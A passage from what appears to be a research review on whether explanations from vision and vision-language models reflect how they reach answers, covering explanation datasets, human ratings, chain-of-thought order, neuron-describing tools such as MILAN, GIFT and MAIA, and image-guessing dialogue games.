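This claim has some merit, because NLX-GPT can draw on the internal activity that produced the answer while it generates the reason, whereas PJ-X's explainer receives only part of that activity. But NLX-GPT may not use that activity in its explanation. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) point out in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* that a large network could learn to answer and to imitate human reasons without relying on the same information for both.

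Suppose one part of a network outputs "yellow" for any question about a banana's colour, while another part detects the banana in the image and generates "because the peel is yellow". The explanation is true of the picture, but the peel's colour did not influence the answer, since the model would still answer "yellow" if the banana were black.

NLX-GPT can also explain another system's answer if a developer inserts it after the question. If the other system guessed "surfing" from the question alone, NLX-GPT might still generate "because he is riding a wave". A reason can therefore fit an answer without reflecting how the answer was produced. NLX-GPT's reasons for its own answers may still be faithful, because the answer and the reason may depend on the same features.

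Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed two tests of whether answers and explanations are linked inside a model. One adds noise and checks whether answers and explanations get worse at similar noise levels. The other checks whether the parts of the input that matter most for the answer also matter for the explanation. Language models trained to answer and explain together did well on both tests, which is evidence of a link. However, these models handled only text, and although a faithful explanation requires such a link, the link doesn't guarantee that an explanation is faithful.

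In *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, Ambsdorf (2023) tested how GPT-2's inputs affect the faithfulness of e-UG's explanations. Ambsdorf expected the explanations to be most faithful when GPT-2 received only UNITER's vectors, and least faithful when it received only the text of the question and answer. To measure faithfulness, Ambsdorf compared how important each question word was for the answer and for the explanation. As expected, on e-SNLI-VE, where a model judges whether an image supports a sentence, the similarity was 0.65 with only the vectors, 0.52 with all inputs and 0.45 with only the text.

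On VQA-X, a set of questions with human explanations, the result was reversed, with a similarity of 0.60 when GPT-2 received only the text and 0.49 when it received only the vectors. GPT-2 thus agreed with UNITER more when it received nothing from UNITER except the answer than when it depended on UNITER entirely. Two networks can rely on the same words without sharing any computation, so such agreement doesn't establish a shared cause. The simulatability results of Mayne and colleagues are better evidence for self-explanation, although they too come from text questions.

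### Where the training explanations come from

None of the main training datasets records how a model reached an answer. For VQA-X, Park and colleagues asked people to justify answers to questions about photographs, and collected 41,817 explanations. The researchers left out questions such as "What is the color of the banana?" because people find it hard to give reasons for seeing a colour. When the PJ-X model was trained on these explanations, judges found 45.1% of its sentences at least as good as a person's, compared with 34.5% when it was trained on image descriptions.

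The same researchers built ACT-X, which has three explanations for each of 18,030 photographs of activities. Workers completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because…", with the correct activity already filled in. They were therefore justifying a label they had been given, and their reasons may differ from how they would have recognised the activity themselves.

In *VQA-E*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2018) assembled 269,786 explanations from existing captions. Their program picks the caption closest in meaning to the question and answer, turns the question and answer into a statement, and merges the statement with the caption. It discards results that are too dissimilar to the question and answer. It produced usable explanations for 90% of questions starting with "what sport is", but for only 4% of those starting with "do you", which often concern feelings or behaviour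 that captions don't describe. People rated the relevance of the merged sentences at 4.23 out of 5, against 2.72 for the unmerged captions. Some of that gain came from how relevance was judged, because raters considered whether they could infer the answer, and merging can put the answer into the sentence.

e-SNLI-VE, the largest of the three datasets in *e-ViL*, has about 430,000 explanations. Most come from a text dataset in which people explained how two sentences were related. The researchers replaced one sentence with the photograph it described, so most of the explanations were originally about a caption and not a picture. At first, 36% were of low quality for the new task. Filtering reduced this to about 25% in the training data.

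*CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) avoided human errors by using computer-generated scenes of cubes, balls and cylinders. Each scene comes with a scene graph, which lists the objects, their properties and their positions, and each question comes with a small program that computes the answer from the graph. The researchers recorded which objects the program selected and inserted descriptions of them into sentence templates to produce the explanations. For example, if the question is how many cyan objects are to the right of a purple metallic ball and the answer is 1, the explanation is that there is a cyan cylinder to the right of the ball.

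The 3.6 million explanations in CLEVR-X are correct by construction, but they describe what the program did, not what a neural network trained on them does. The network may guess the number from the wording of the question and still learn to generate the sentence about the cylinder.

In *Uni-NLX*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023) used ChatGPT to write explanations. ChatGPT turned long image descriptions into 123,000 sets of question, answer and reason. For another 144,000 examples, it received only the name of an object category and described typical features, which the researchers paired with photographs of that category. A model trained on these pairs could learn to mention a red crest for a cardinal whose head is hidden, much as the bird captioning system did when it relied on the label.

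For all these datasets, training raises the probability of a reference sentence. The part of the loss that concerns the explanation is

loss = −log p(reference explanation | image, question, answer)

Averaged over many examples, the training loss is lowest when the model generates each explanation as often as the human writers would. The loss takes into account the model's answer but not how the model reached it. If two models both answer "surfing", one because of the board in the picture and the other because the question mentions the sea, training pushes both towards "because he is riding a wave". It would even penalise the second model for an accurate report such as "because questions about the sea are often about surfing", since people who justify an answer from a picture describe the picture.

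Wu and Mooney's filter is a partial exception, because it selects training sentences based on what the answering network used. But it can only select from reasons people gave, so no sentence is suitable if the network relied on something nobody mentioned.

Sammani and Deligiannis acknowledge in a footnote that explanations of this kind add information about the predicted outcome rather than describe the model's decision-making. This is more accurate than the claim in the earlier *NLX-GPT* paper, which they co-wrote. But they later describe "red breast" and similar phrases in Uni-NLX's explanations as concepts that influenced the prediction.

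### How people rated the explanations

*e-ViL* compared systems by having people rate their explanations on VQA-X, e-SNLI-VE and VCR, whose questions about film scenes require common sense. The ratings covered 300 questions per dataset that each system had answered correctly. Three crowd workers first answered each question themselves and then judged whether the explanation justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as 2/3, "weak no" as 1/3 and "no" as 0. Workers rated a human explanation alongside each generated one without knowing which was which.

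| Source of the explanation | Rating, VQA-X | Rating, e-SNLI-VE | Rating, VCR | CIDEr, VQA-X | BERTScore, VQA-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 65.4 | 59.6 | 52.7 | 82.7 | 84.6 |
| Wu and Mooney's base model | 63.2 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 87.0 | 85.2 |
| RVT | 67.1 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 52.5 | 85.7 |
| e-UG | 71.5 | 68.9 | 65.1 | 74.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-2 without the image | not rated | not rated | not rated | 49.9 | 85.3 |
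| People | 84.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 | – | – |

RVT gives GPT-2 the question, the answer and the names of objects detected in the image. Wu and Mooney's base model lacks their filter and extra loss term, so its ratings don't show whether either helped.

e-UG did best on every dataset, partly because its explanations fit the images better. Workers marked 15.9% of them as untrue to the image, compared with 25.0% for PJ-X. They found that about a quarter of the explanations from each system failed to justify the answer sufficiently. In a later study with the same rating procedure, Sammani and colleagues reported 83.2 for NLX-GPT on VQA-X, close to the 84.5 for human explanations in the original study.

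All these ratings measure plausibility. The greyscale experiment by Sieker and colleagues showed that an explanation can fit the picture people see without reflecting the input the system received.

*e-ViL* also assumes that any explanation of a wrong answer is false, and gives it zero in the overall score. This rule is reasonable if an explanation is supposed to justify an answer, but it is a poor way to find out how a model works, because it gives no credit to an explanation that identifies the cause of a mistake.

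The text-overlap scores matched the ratings much better on some datasets than on others. METEOR's correlation with the ratings was 0.438 on VQA-X, but 0.186 on e-SNLI-VE and 0.113 on VCR, where many different reasons can fit one answer. BLEU, ROUGE (another word-overlap score) and CIDEr had no statistically significant correlation with the ratings on VCR. Even on VQA-X, the two systems with the highest CIDEr scores received the lowest ratings.

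An explainer can also get high overlap scores without the image. GPT-2 without the image had a higher BERTScore on VQA-X than PJ-X or Wu and Mooney's base model. In Ambsdorf's experiments, a version of e-UG whose GPT-2 received only the question and answer scored 21.6 on METEOR, while the full system scored 20.6. An explainer that received only the answer scored 18.0. On VQA-X, the explanation can often be guessed from the answer. For example, the answer "tennis" makes "they are holding tennis rackets" a likely explanation.

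The generated explanations also differ in a way that the scores don't measure. One e-SNLI-VE example paired a photograph of someone riding a horse with the sentence "A person is at a diner, ordering an omelette". The full e-UG generated the explanation that a person can't ride a horse and order an omelette at the same time, while the version without UNITER's vectors generated the explanation that a person can't be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time.

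Sammani and colleagues tried a measure that doesn't need a reference sentence. They gave a separate language model the question and the explanation and had it predict the answer. For example, it predicted "giraffe" from "it has a long neck and black spots". It was right for 77.8% of NLX-GPT's explanations on VQA-X and 86.4% of human ones. This measures how well an explanation points to the answer, but the banana model in the earlier example would also score well, since "the peel is yellow" clearly points to "yellow".

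### Answering first or reasoning first

Developers of the early systems usually trained a separate model for each task. Uni-NLX replaced seven such models with one by phrasing every task as a question, with comparable scores. General-purpose VLMs are trained to follow instructions, so a user can ask for a reason in the conversation. They need no separate explainer or special training on VQA-X.

Recent research therefore studies the explanations VLMs give when asked, as Javadov and colleagues did in their 2026 tests. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) had several VLMs answer questions and explain their answers, then edited the images and found substantial gaps in faithfulness. General VLMs learn from far more varied material than VQA-X, but the argument about imitation still applies wherever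 they learn to explain from examples of good explanations.

With a general VLM, a developer or user can often choose whether the answer or the reasoning comes first. If the answer comes first, the probability of the whole output is

p(answer | image, question) × p(reason | image, question, answer)

NLX-GPT generates its answer before its explanation, as does a VLM that answers a question and is then asked "Why?". Changing the explanation therefore cannot change the answer. The explanation can still be accurate, just as a person can accurately explain a decision afterwards.

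If the model writes a chain of thought first, the probability becomes

p(reasoning | image, question) × p(answer | image, question, reasoning)

When a model generates a rationale before answering, the answer can depend on that text. Multimodal-CoT, an early system of this kind, generated a rationale and used it to infer the answer. The survey *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025) lists later projects including the Visual CoT dataset and benchmark, LlamaV-o1 for step-by-step visual reasoning, and Reason-RFT, which applies reinforcement learning to visual reasoning.

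A model can write its reasoning first and still ignore it when answering, because in the second formula the answer also takes the image and the question as inputs. Only a stricter design, in which the answering step receives only the text, rules this out. With an ordinary VLM, researchers can use the same test as for driving models: replace the reasoning, for example with "the peel is black", and see whether the answer changes.

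The model may also have selected an answer before it writes the first word. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a model must implicitly predict an answer to generate a reason for it. Using commonsense questions, they trained one language model on reasons alone and another on answers and reasons together. A separate model could infer the correct answer from 53% of the first model's reasons and 62% of the second's. Learning the answers apparently helped the model produce reasons that supported them. If a VLM works this way, its chain of thought may be a justification of the answer, even though it appears first.

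Reinforcement learning affects the two orders differently. If a developer rewards a VLM only for correct answers, a reason written after the answer can't affect the reward, but reasoning written before it can, if it helps the model reach the correct answer. Such training gives the earlier reasoning a function that it doesn't have when a model only imitates human explanations. However, the reward doesn't depend on whether a person reading the reasoning would understand how the model used it.

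## Can captions and questions be used to examine a second vision model?

Researchers can also use a captioning or VQA model to examine a different vision model. They give it images chosen for how the other model responded to them, such as images that activate a certain neuron or that a classifier gets wrong. Some methods then test the hypotheses that the descriptions suggest, while others only produce the descriptions.

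### Describing what activates a neuron

A neuron in a vision network is a unit that outputs a number, its activation, in response to part of an image. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a method that describes in words what a neuron responds to. MILAN first searches a large collection for the 15 images that activate the neuron most, and marks the regions where its activation is in the top 1%.

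A captioning model then proposes descriptions of what these regions have in common. Ordinary caption datasets are poorly suited to training this model because each caption describes the whole scene in one image. The researchers therefore had three people describe each neuron's set of regions, for about 20,000 neurons from seven networks. They also trained a language model on the text of these descriptions alone, to estimate how often people would use a given description regardless of the neuron.

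MILAN scores each candidate description d for a set of regions E as

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The first term is high if the description fits the regions. The second term lowers the score of generic descriptions, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. One neuron in the paper responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the scores for such a neuron might be:

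| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | 0.10 | 0.05 | −2.30 | −1.70 | 0.69 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.08 | 0.001 | −2.53 | −1.14 | 4.38 |
| "grass hoof lawn animals" | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | −9.21 | −5.99 | 6.91 |

Without the penalty, "animals" scores highest, although it would fit many other neurons equally well. With λ = 0.2, the value MILAN uses, the more specific description scores highest. With the full penalty, the garbled phrase scores highest because it is so rare. MILAN also guards against such phrases by scoring only 50 candidates that have a high probability under the captioning model.

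On four networks left out of training, MILAN's agreement with human descriptions was between 0.31 and 0.38 on BERTScore, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 without the penalty. Hernandez and colleagues treat this comparison as a sanity check. The people had described the same 15 images, so agreement with them doesn't show what else might activate the neuron. MILAN also made mistakes with unfamiliar content. It described one neuron as responding to "noodle dishes" when the images included brass instruments, and it left out cupcakes when describing a neuron that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes.

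A better test used a classifier that the researchers had given a shortcut by printing the correct class name in a corner of half its training images. Its accuracy was 69.9% on test images without misleading text and 58.8% on test images with random class names. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while deleting neurons chosen without the descriptions raised it by less than one point. The gain from using the descriptions was 3.1 points when the researchers didn't use the misleading images to decide how many neurons to delete.

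The descriptions helped the researchers find neurons that contributed to the errors, although more than half of the lost accuracy was not recovered. The researchers also knew which words to search for, but someone looking for an unknown shortcut would not.

Newer methods often test a description on images that were not used to write it. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model writes a description from up to five strongly activating examples, then labels held-out examples as matching it or not. Adding heatmaps to the examples typically raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 0.2. However, the examples that should not match are random, so a description that is too broad can still pass. For example, "food" would distinguish pictures of noodles from random street scenes almost as well as "noodles" would.

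### Captioning a classifier's mistakes

Captions can also help to explain why a classifier fails on certain images. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, call their method Bias-to-Text. It captions the images of one class that the classifier got wrong and extracts the most common keywords. It then scores each keyword a with CLIP:

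score(a) = average similarity to the misclassified images − average similarity to the correctly classified images

A word that fits both groups scores near zero. For waterbirds, "bird" scored −0.09 and "bamboo" scored 2.85.

The method recovered several known shortcuts. For a classifier that often failed to recognise blond men as blond, it found the keyword "man". For waterbirds photographed on land, it found "forest" and "bamboo". It also produced new hypotheses. For example, ants that a classifier labelled "bee" often appeared with flowers, which suggests that the classifier associates flowers with bees.

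Kim, Mo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword. This is weak support for the score, because both quantities compare the same CLIP similarities for correct and incorrect images. Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They used the keywords to group the training images, then trained a classifier to do well on its worst group. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst group rose from 62.6% to 90.7%, about the same as the 89.9% achieved with human group labels.

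This shows that the keywords identify the images on which the classifier fails, but they may not describe the cause. For instance, the blond men might have shorter or darker hair than the blond women, and the classifier might respond to the hair. Likewise, ants on flowers may be smaller in the picture or partly hidden. Painting out the flower and running the classifier again would help show whether the flower itself causes the error.

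A pattern in the captions may also reflect an error in the data. For example, the keyword "bee" turned up for images that were labelled "fly" but that a classifier had called "bee". The images showed bees, so the labels were wrong.

### Checking a general rule by editing images

*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) starts from changes known to affect the classifier. It first generates, for each of many images, a slightly altered version that flips the classifier's output. A VLM or a specialised captioning model then describes the difference within each pair, for example that a red object became purple. A language model receives these descriptions along with the classifier's outputs and proposes general rules, such as "class 1 means that a red object is present".

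The next step is to test the rules. A VQA model determines which images in a new set contain the concept named in a rule. GIFT discards concepts that have little statistical association with the output. For the rest, an image-editing model adds the concept where it is missing and removes it where it is present. If M(x) is the classifier's output for image x, either 0 or 1, the effect of an edit is

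M(x with the concept) − M(x without the concept)

The causal concept effect is the average, over all images, of the model's output with the concept present minus its output with the concept absent. Suppose 60 images lack a red object and 40 contain one. If adding a red object changes 20 outputs from 0 to 1, removing it changes 25 from 1 to 0, and no other output changes, the effect is 45/100, or 45%.

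The researchers tested GIFT on 12 classifiers that they had trained to detect a particular kind of object, such as a yellow rubber object, in computer-generated CLEVR scenes. GIFT was not given the kind of object each classifier detected, but it ranked the correct one first in 11 cases. When the captioning model described each image separately instead of describing the change between images, the number of correct top-ranked results fell to 4.

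In the one failure, the correct rule was "red metal object", but the language model generated only "red object" and "metal object", which had effects of 43% and 12%. When the researchers combined the two by hand, the correct rule had an effect of 62%. GIFT can help a person find a rule it did not generate, provided it generated the parts.

For a classifier that labels faces "old" or "young", testing by editing gave quite different results from measuring statistical association. In the updated results of Zablocki and colleagues, a receding hairline was more strongly associated with "old" than glasses were (29.9% against 16.5%), but its causal effect was only 2.0%, compared with 11.5% for glasses. Glasses combined with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes had an effect of 26.8%.

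A third experiment used a driving classifier with a planted shortcut. Its training data marked scenes with vehicles on the left as "cannot turn right". GIFT measured an effect of 51% for "dense traffic" and 45% for "dense traffic in left lane", so the planted shortcut came second. Adding dense traffic to a scene may well put cars in the left lane too, so both results could reflect the same shortcut. Methods that had a language model guess possible biases in advance did not propose the left lane. In an earlier study, 65% of people who inspected the altered images noticed the shortcut.

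*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), a later method, doesn't need an initial collection of images. It optimises text prompts until an image generator produces pictures that strongly activate a classifier, and a language model turns what these pictures show into a general explanation. Such a picture may contain many features of the class, so finding out which of them matter would take further edits.

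### An agent that designs its own experiments

GIFT follows a fixed sequence of steps. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that can instead choose its next experiment based on the last result. MAIA consists of a VLM, GPT-4V, and a set of software tools. To describe a neuron, for example, the VLM writes a short program, receives the resulting images and activations, and repeats the process until it has an answer.

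One tool finds the 15 images that activate the neuron most. Others generate images from text, edit existing images and log the results. If the top images show bow ties, for example, MAIA can generate images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child and compare the activations. A separate copy of the VLM, with no information about earlier experiments, can describe the images, so a favoured hypothesis is less likely to influence the description.

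To test MAIA against known answers, the researchers built 85 artificial neurons from an image-segmentation system. Some responded to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges who saw the correct answer preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time. On the quarter of the neurons that human experts had also described, the judges preferred MAIA's description to the expert's 53% of the time. These comparisons don't show how often MAIA was right, and the artificial neurons detected only simple concepts.

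In another experiment, Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on images of four dog breeds, each usually shown against a particular kind of background. The test images paired breeds and backgrounds differently. MAIA ran experiments on 50 informative neurons to find those that responded to a breed regardless of the background, and the researchers retrained the last layer using only the selected neurons.

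| How the neurons were chosen | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (original classifier) | 512 | 73.1% |
| Statistical selection | 22 | 75.7% |
| MILAN | 23 | 78.6% |
| MILAN's approach with GPT-4V | 23 | 69.0% |
| MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |
| Statistical selection using balanced images | 22 | 86.5% |

GPT-4V did worse than no selection when it only described a fixed set of images for each neuron, so MAIA's advantage probably came from its experiments, not just from a better VLM. But images with balanced backgrounds gave an even better result, so MAIA is mainly useful to developers who don't have such images.

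MAIA is not fully reliable. Its image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, and Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions from too few examples. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with the newer GPT-4o, it failed to describe about 30 neurons on the first attempt. The open VLMs tried in place of GPT-4o could not write working programs or lost track of the images in long prompts. Later work includes OpenMAIA (2025), a version based on open-source models, and *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to explain vision neurons iteratively.

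### Putting activations into words

A trained decoder can also turn a network's activations into text directly. TExplain and DeViL do this for image classifiers, and a growing number of similar methods exist for language models. As *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes, Patchscopes and SelfIE insert an activation into a model's own forward pass and have the model describe it. LatentQA and Activation Oracles train a model to answer questions about activations.

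As with TExplain, such a decoder may draw on what it learned in training instead of the activation. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) raises this problem for decoders that learn to answer questions. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested for it by comparing two methods with a baseline that had no access to the internal state of the model under study, and neither method did better than the baseline. Those results are for language models, but the same control would suit vision models. If a captioning model given only the photograph generates the same words as a decoder given a classifier's features, the words are no evidence of what the features contain.

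*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) avoids a separate decoder by using parts of the VLM under study. VLMs read printed text in images with certain attention heads, which are components that pass information between positions in the input. The researchers identified these heads and combined their weights into one matrix that converts the activity at each image position into words. This worked from the point where the image enters the language model, even for image regions without text.

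They then tested whether this activity affected the output. When they subtracted one pattern and added another, the VLM Qwen3-VL-2B described a picture of an ant on a plant as showing an iPod in the ant's place. A decoder relying only on its own knowledge could not produce this result, because the edit changed the VLM's activity and, with it, the VLM's output. The patterns can therefore control the description, but the test doesn't show whether the VLM uses them in the same way when it classifies an image or answers a question.

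### Errors from the describer

The main objection to all these methods is that the describer's mistakes and vocabulary become part of the explanation. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, explains features that a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler components, has found in a vision model. The language model that writes the explanation receives only captions of small image patches, with a number for how strongly each patch activated the feature. One caption describes a patch of sky as "serene and peaceful", which is more likely to reflect the captioner's style than anything the feature detects. If the captioner leaves out the texture that activates the feature, the explanation can't include it either.

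A limited vocabulary causes similar omissions. TEXTER selects its explanations from a prepared list of concepts, and Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that it can't find a concept missing from the list. *CoSy* (2024) makes a related criticism of MILAN, that relying on one labelled dataset limits it on other material. Using several captioners helps somewhat. When Kim, Mo and colleagues compared five, all found "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one found "rainforest". They warn that captioners trained on web images may be of little use on medical or satellite images.

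The reply to this objection is that a hypothesis from an unreliable source can still be tested fairly. For each CLEVR classifier, the language model in GIFT proposed between two and six rules, and the edits usually identified the correct one. This reply is good when the test depends more on the model under study than on the describer. For example, deleting a neuron and measuring accuracy requires no captioner.

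Image edits meet this condition less well. If a rule is correct and the classifier, the VQA model and the editor make no mistakes, every edit should change the output, for an effect of 100%. In GIFT's 11 successes, the correct rules scored between 24% and 72%. The correct rule "metal object" scored 24% for one classifier, while the incomplete rule "red object" scored 43% for another. The scores can therefore rank rules for a single classifier, but a low score doesn't show that a rule is wrong. An editor that changes more than the named concept can also make a wrong rule appear to work. Adding an irrelevant object with the same editor would show how often the editing alone changes the output.

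Intervention can only test hypotheses that have been proposed. The language models used to propose biases in the driving classifier didn't include the left lane in their proposals, so editing would not have exposed it. MAIA's evaluation on real neurons has the same weakness, because its test images come from the descriptions under comparison. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but every description mentions only trains, the test may never include a dog.

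## What does a conversation about an image reveal about the model?

A reader who doubts a one-sentence explanation has nothing else to check it against. In a conversation, the reader can ask what else is in the picture, compare the answers, or ask what a heatmap means. But the replies are also generated text, and they can sound right without reflecting what produced the model's output. A clear example comes from a game in which one network has to identify a photograph by questioning another.

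### The image-guessing game

Early visual dialogue systems learned by imitating recorded conversations between two people. Training pushed each of the model's answers towards the one the person had given. The conversation then continued from the person's answer, so the model's answers never affected what came next.

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) gave the conversation a goal in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their game has two networks, A-BOT and Q-BOT. A-BOT receives a photograph and answers questions about it. Q-BOT asks the questions and receives only a one-sentence caption, such as "Two zebra are walking around their pen at the zoo". After each answer, Q-BOT predicts the feature vector that a standard image network computes from the photograph. At the end, the researchers rank a collection of images by how close their vectors are to Q-BOT's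 prediction and check how high the photograph ranks.

Both networks receive the same reward after each round:

reward in round t = d_{t−1} − d_t

Here d_t is the distance between Q-BOT's prediction after round t and the true vector. If the distance starts at 10 and goes to 8, 9 and 6 over three rounds, the rewards are 2, −1 and 3. They add up to 4, the total improvement from 10 to 6.

Das and colleagues had two reasons for making the networks communicate in words. People can read the conversation and later take the place of either network. Words also prevent A-BOT from ignoring the questions and simply sending the feature vector, which it could do if the networks exchanged lists of numbers.

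Training on the reward alone doesn't keep the words meaningful to people. In a small artificial world of objects with different shapes, colours and styles, two networks trained from scratch with arbitrary symbols developed a private code, with one symbol for asking about colour and another for answering "red". For photographs, the researchers therefore trained both networks on human dialogues first, then added the reward using REINFORCE, as in the bird captioning system. Q-BOT's questions then became less like human ones and shifted towards those that A-BOT was good at answering.

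### People in the questioner's place

*Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the game training also made A-BOT more useful to people. In its version of the game, GuessWhich, a crowd worker read a caption, asked A-BOT nine questions, and then clicked on images in a pool of similar ones until they found the right one. Half of the 560 games used an A-BOT trained only on human dialogues, and the other half used one that also had the game training.

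Workers found the image on their 6.86th guess on average with the first version and on their 7.19th with the second, a difference within the margin of error. They also rated the two versions about equally for accuracy, consistency and understanding of the image. Teams in which Q-BOT asked the questions needed fewer guesses:

| Questioner | A-BOT trained on human dialogues only | A-BOT with game training |
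|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Q-BOT trained on human dialogues only | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Q-BOT with game training | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Replacing A-BOT changes little in any row, while replacing Q-BOT makes a clear difference in both columns. The benefit of game training therefore seems to have come mostly from Q-BOT, which is the part a person replaces.

These scores don't measure how much the questioner learned from the conversation, because the caption was available before the first question. To measure that, researchers have to corrupt either the caption or the conversation and leave the other intact.

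### What Q-BOT's guess depended on

In *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017) tested the version of the two networks trained only on human dialogues. In some tests, they gave A-BOT random noise instead of the photograph. In others, they replaced the words of the caption, the questions or the answers with random words. They measured where the right photograph ranked among about 40,000 images. A percentile of 93 means it ranked above 93% of them, and random guessing would give 50.

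| What the researchers replaced | Percentile after round 1 | Percentile after round 10 | Loss at round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.1 | 92.6 | – |
| Photograph | 93.1 | 92.2 | 0.4 |
| Answers | 93.0 | 91.7 | 0.8 |
| Questions | 92.5 | 89.6 | 3.0 |
| Caption | 50.0 | 52.5 | 40.1 |

(The losses are the paper's own figures and differ slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

Even in undisturbed games, Q-BOT's guess was no better after ten rounds than after one. With a random caption, ten rounds of dialogue raised the percentile only from 50.0 to 52.5. The random caption may have hurt the guess partly by making the questions and answers worse, since both networks receive it. But the small losses in the other rows confirm that Q-BOT made little use of the conversation.

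In one example, the caption described a man standing next to a child on a snowy slope, and Q-BOT asked in every round whether the man was wearing a hat. A-BOT answered "yes" when given the real photograph and "no" when given noise instead. The ranking of the images didn't noticeably change, so Q-BOT's guess didn't depend on A-BOT's answers, even though those answers depended on the photograph.

Random words are unlike anything in the training data, so Mironenco and colleagues also tried a more natural change, swapping "yes" and "no" in A-BOT's answers. These two words make up 45% of the answers in the validation data, so a questioner that relied on the answers should have made a very different guess. But Q-BOT's final percentile was 93.7 when the swapping began at the start of the game and 93.9 when it began at round 8.

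In this model, the answers did not narrow down the choice, although someone reading the log of an ordinary game would naturally think they had, because it shows relevant questions, plausible answers and a good guess. Das and colleagues valued words partly because people can inspect them, and people can read what these two networks exchanged, but the decision that follows a readable conversation does not necessarily depend on it.

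The result applies to one model from 2017. Mironenco and colleagues didn't test the version with game training, which might well behave differently because its reward depends on how much the guess improves during the conversation. The result also doesn't show how a modern VLM would use such a dialogue, but researchers could test that the same way, by changing the answers and seeing whether the guess changes.

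That test would be useful for *Vision-Language Model Dialog Games for Self-Improvement* (2025), in which two VLMs play the game with unlabelled images to produce training data. A dialogue enters the training set only if the guesser picks the right image. This filter checks the final choice but not the individual answers, so false answers can end up in the training data if the guesser would have picked the same image without them.

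### Checking an answer with related questions

A person can check whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, which Q-BOT did not do. Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) built this check into another guessing game in *Can You Explain That?*. A player looks for a secret image among similar ones by questioning a VQA model that often makes mistakes. To help the player judge an answer, the game can show the model's answers to five related questions. A program picks questions with similar meanings from a VQA dataset but leaves out near-paraphrases, which would add little.

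In one game, the obvious choice was an image with a prominent toilet. The explanations suggested that the model also detected a toilet in another image, perhaps because it had mistaken a bathtub or sink for one. The player then asked whether there was a sink, and picked the right image.

Sixty-nine crowd workers played 1,469 controlled games, each with five images. Some workers never received explanations. The others alternated between five games without explanations and five with them, and each received only one of the explanation types in the table.

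| Explanation | Games won with it | Games won by the same group without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 66.7% | 64.9% |
| Answers to related questions | 71.5% | 64.5% |
| Both | 69.0% | 63.3% |

Attention maps alone had no statistically significant effect. For related questions, Ray and colleagues report a gain of 10.3 percentage points, but the baseline includes workers who never received explanations and won less often. Within the same group of players, the gain is about 7 points.

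An earlier set of games seemed to show a much larger benefit. About 60 people in six teams could request explanations, losing two extra points per question if they did. They won 47% of the 157 games in which they requested at least one explanation and 28% of the 49 games in which they requested none.

Players decided which games had explanations, so the gap may have other causes. Keener or more skilful players may have been more likely to request them. Practice may also have contributed, because most games without explanations came early. Players used explanations in 61% of games in the first half of the contest and 91% in the second. Players who ask more questions also have more chances to request an explanation. In the controlled games, the researchers decided when explanations appeared, so the smaller difference there is better evidence of the explanations' effect.

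When independent raters judged an explanation to be wrong, players tended to win less often than with no explanation, possibly because it made them doubt a correct answer. In games where most of the model's answers were wrong, players did better if at least one explanation was sound. Ray and colleagues sorted the games by quality afterwards, so these patterns are weaker evidence than the results from the alternating sessions.

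Related questions have an advantage over an explanation because their answers are further outputs of the model, not claims about it. Suppose a VQA model identifies a bird as a cardinal and gives its red crest as the reason. If it then answers "grey" when asked the crest's colour, the explanation contradicts the model's own output. The answer "red" would prove much less, because it could come from a language prior about cardinals, and even a model that detects the crest correctly may have based the label on something else.

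Agreement between answers is stronger evidence about the model if it produces each answer separately, as Ray and colleagues' VQA model did. In a dialogue, the model's earlier answers are part of its input. Chattopadhyay and colleagues note that A-BOT's errors become part of its conversation history, so it has to correct itself to avoid being consistently wrong. With a general-purpose VLM, a user can reduce this problem by asking a related question about the same image in a new conversation.

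### Asking about a heatmap

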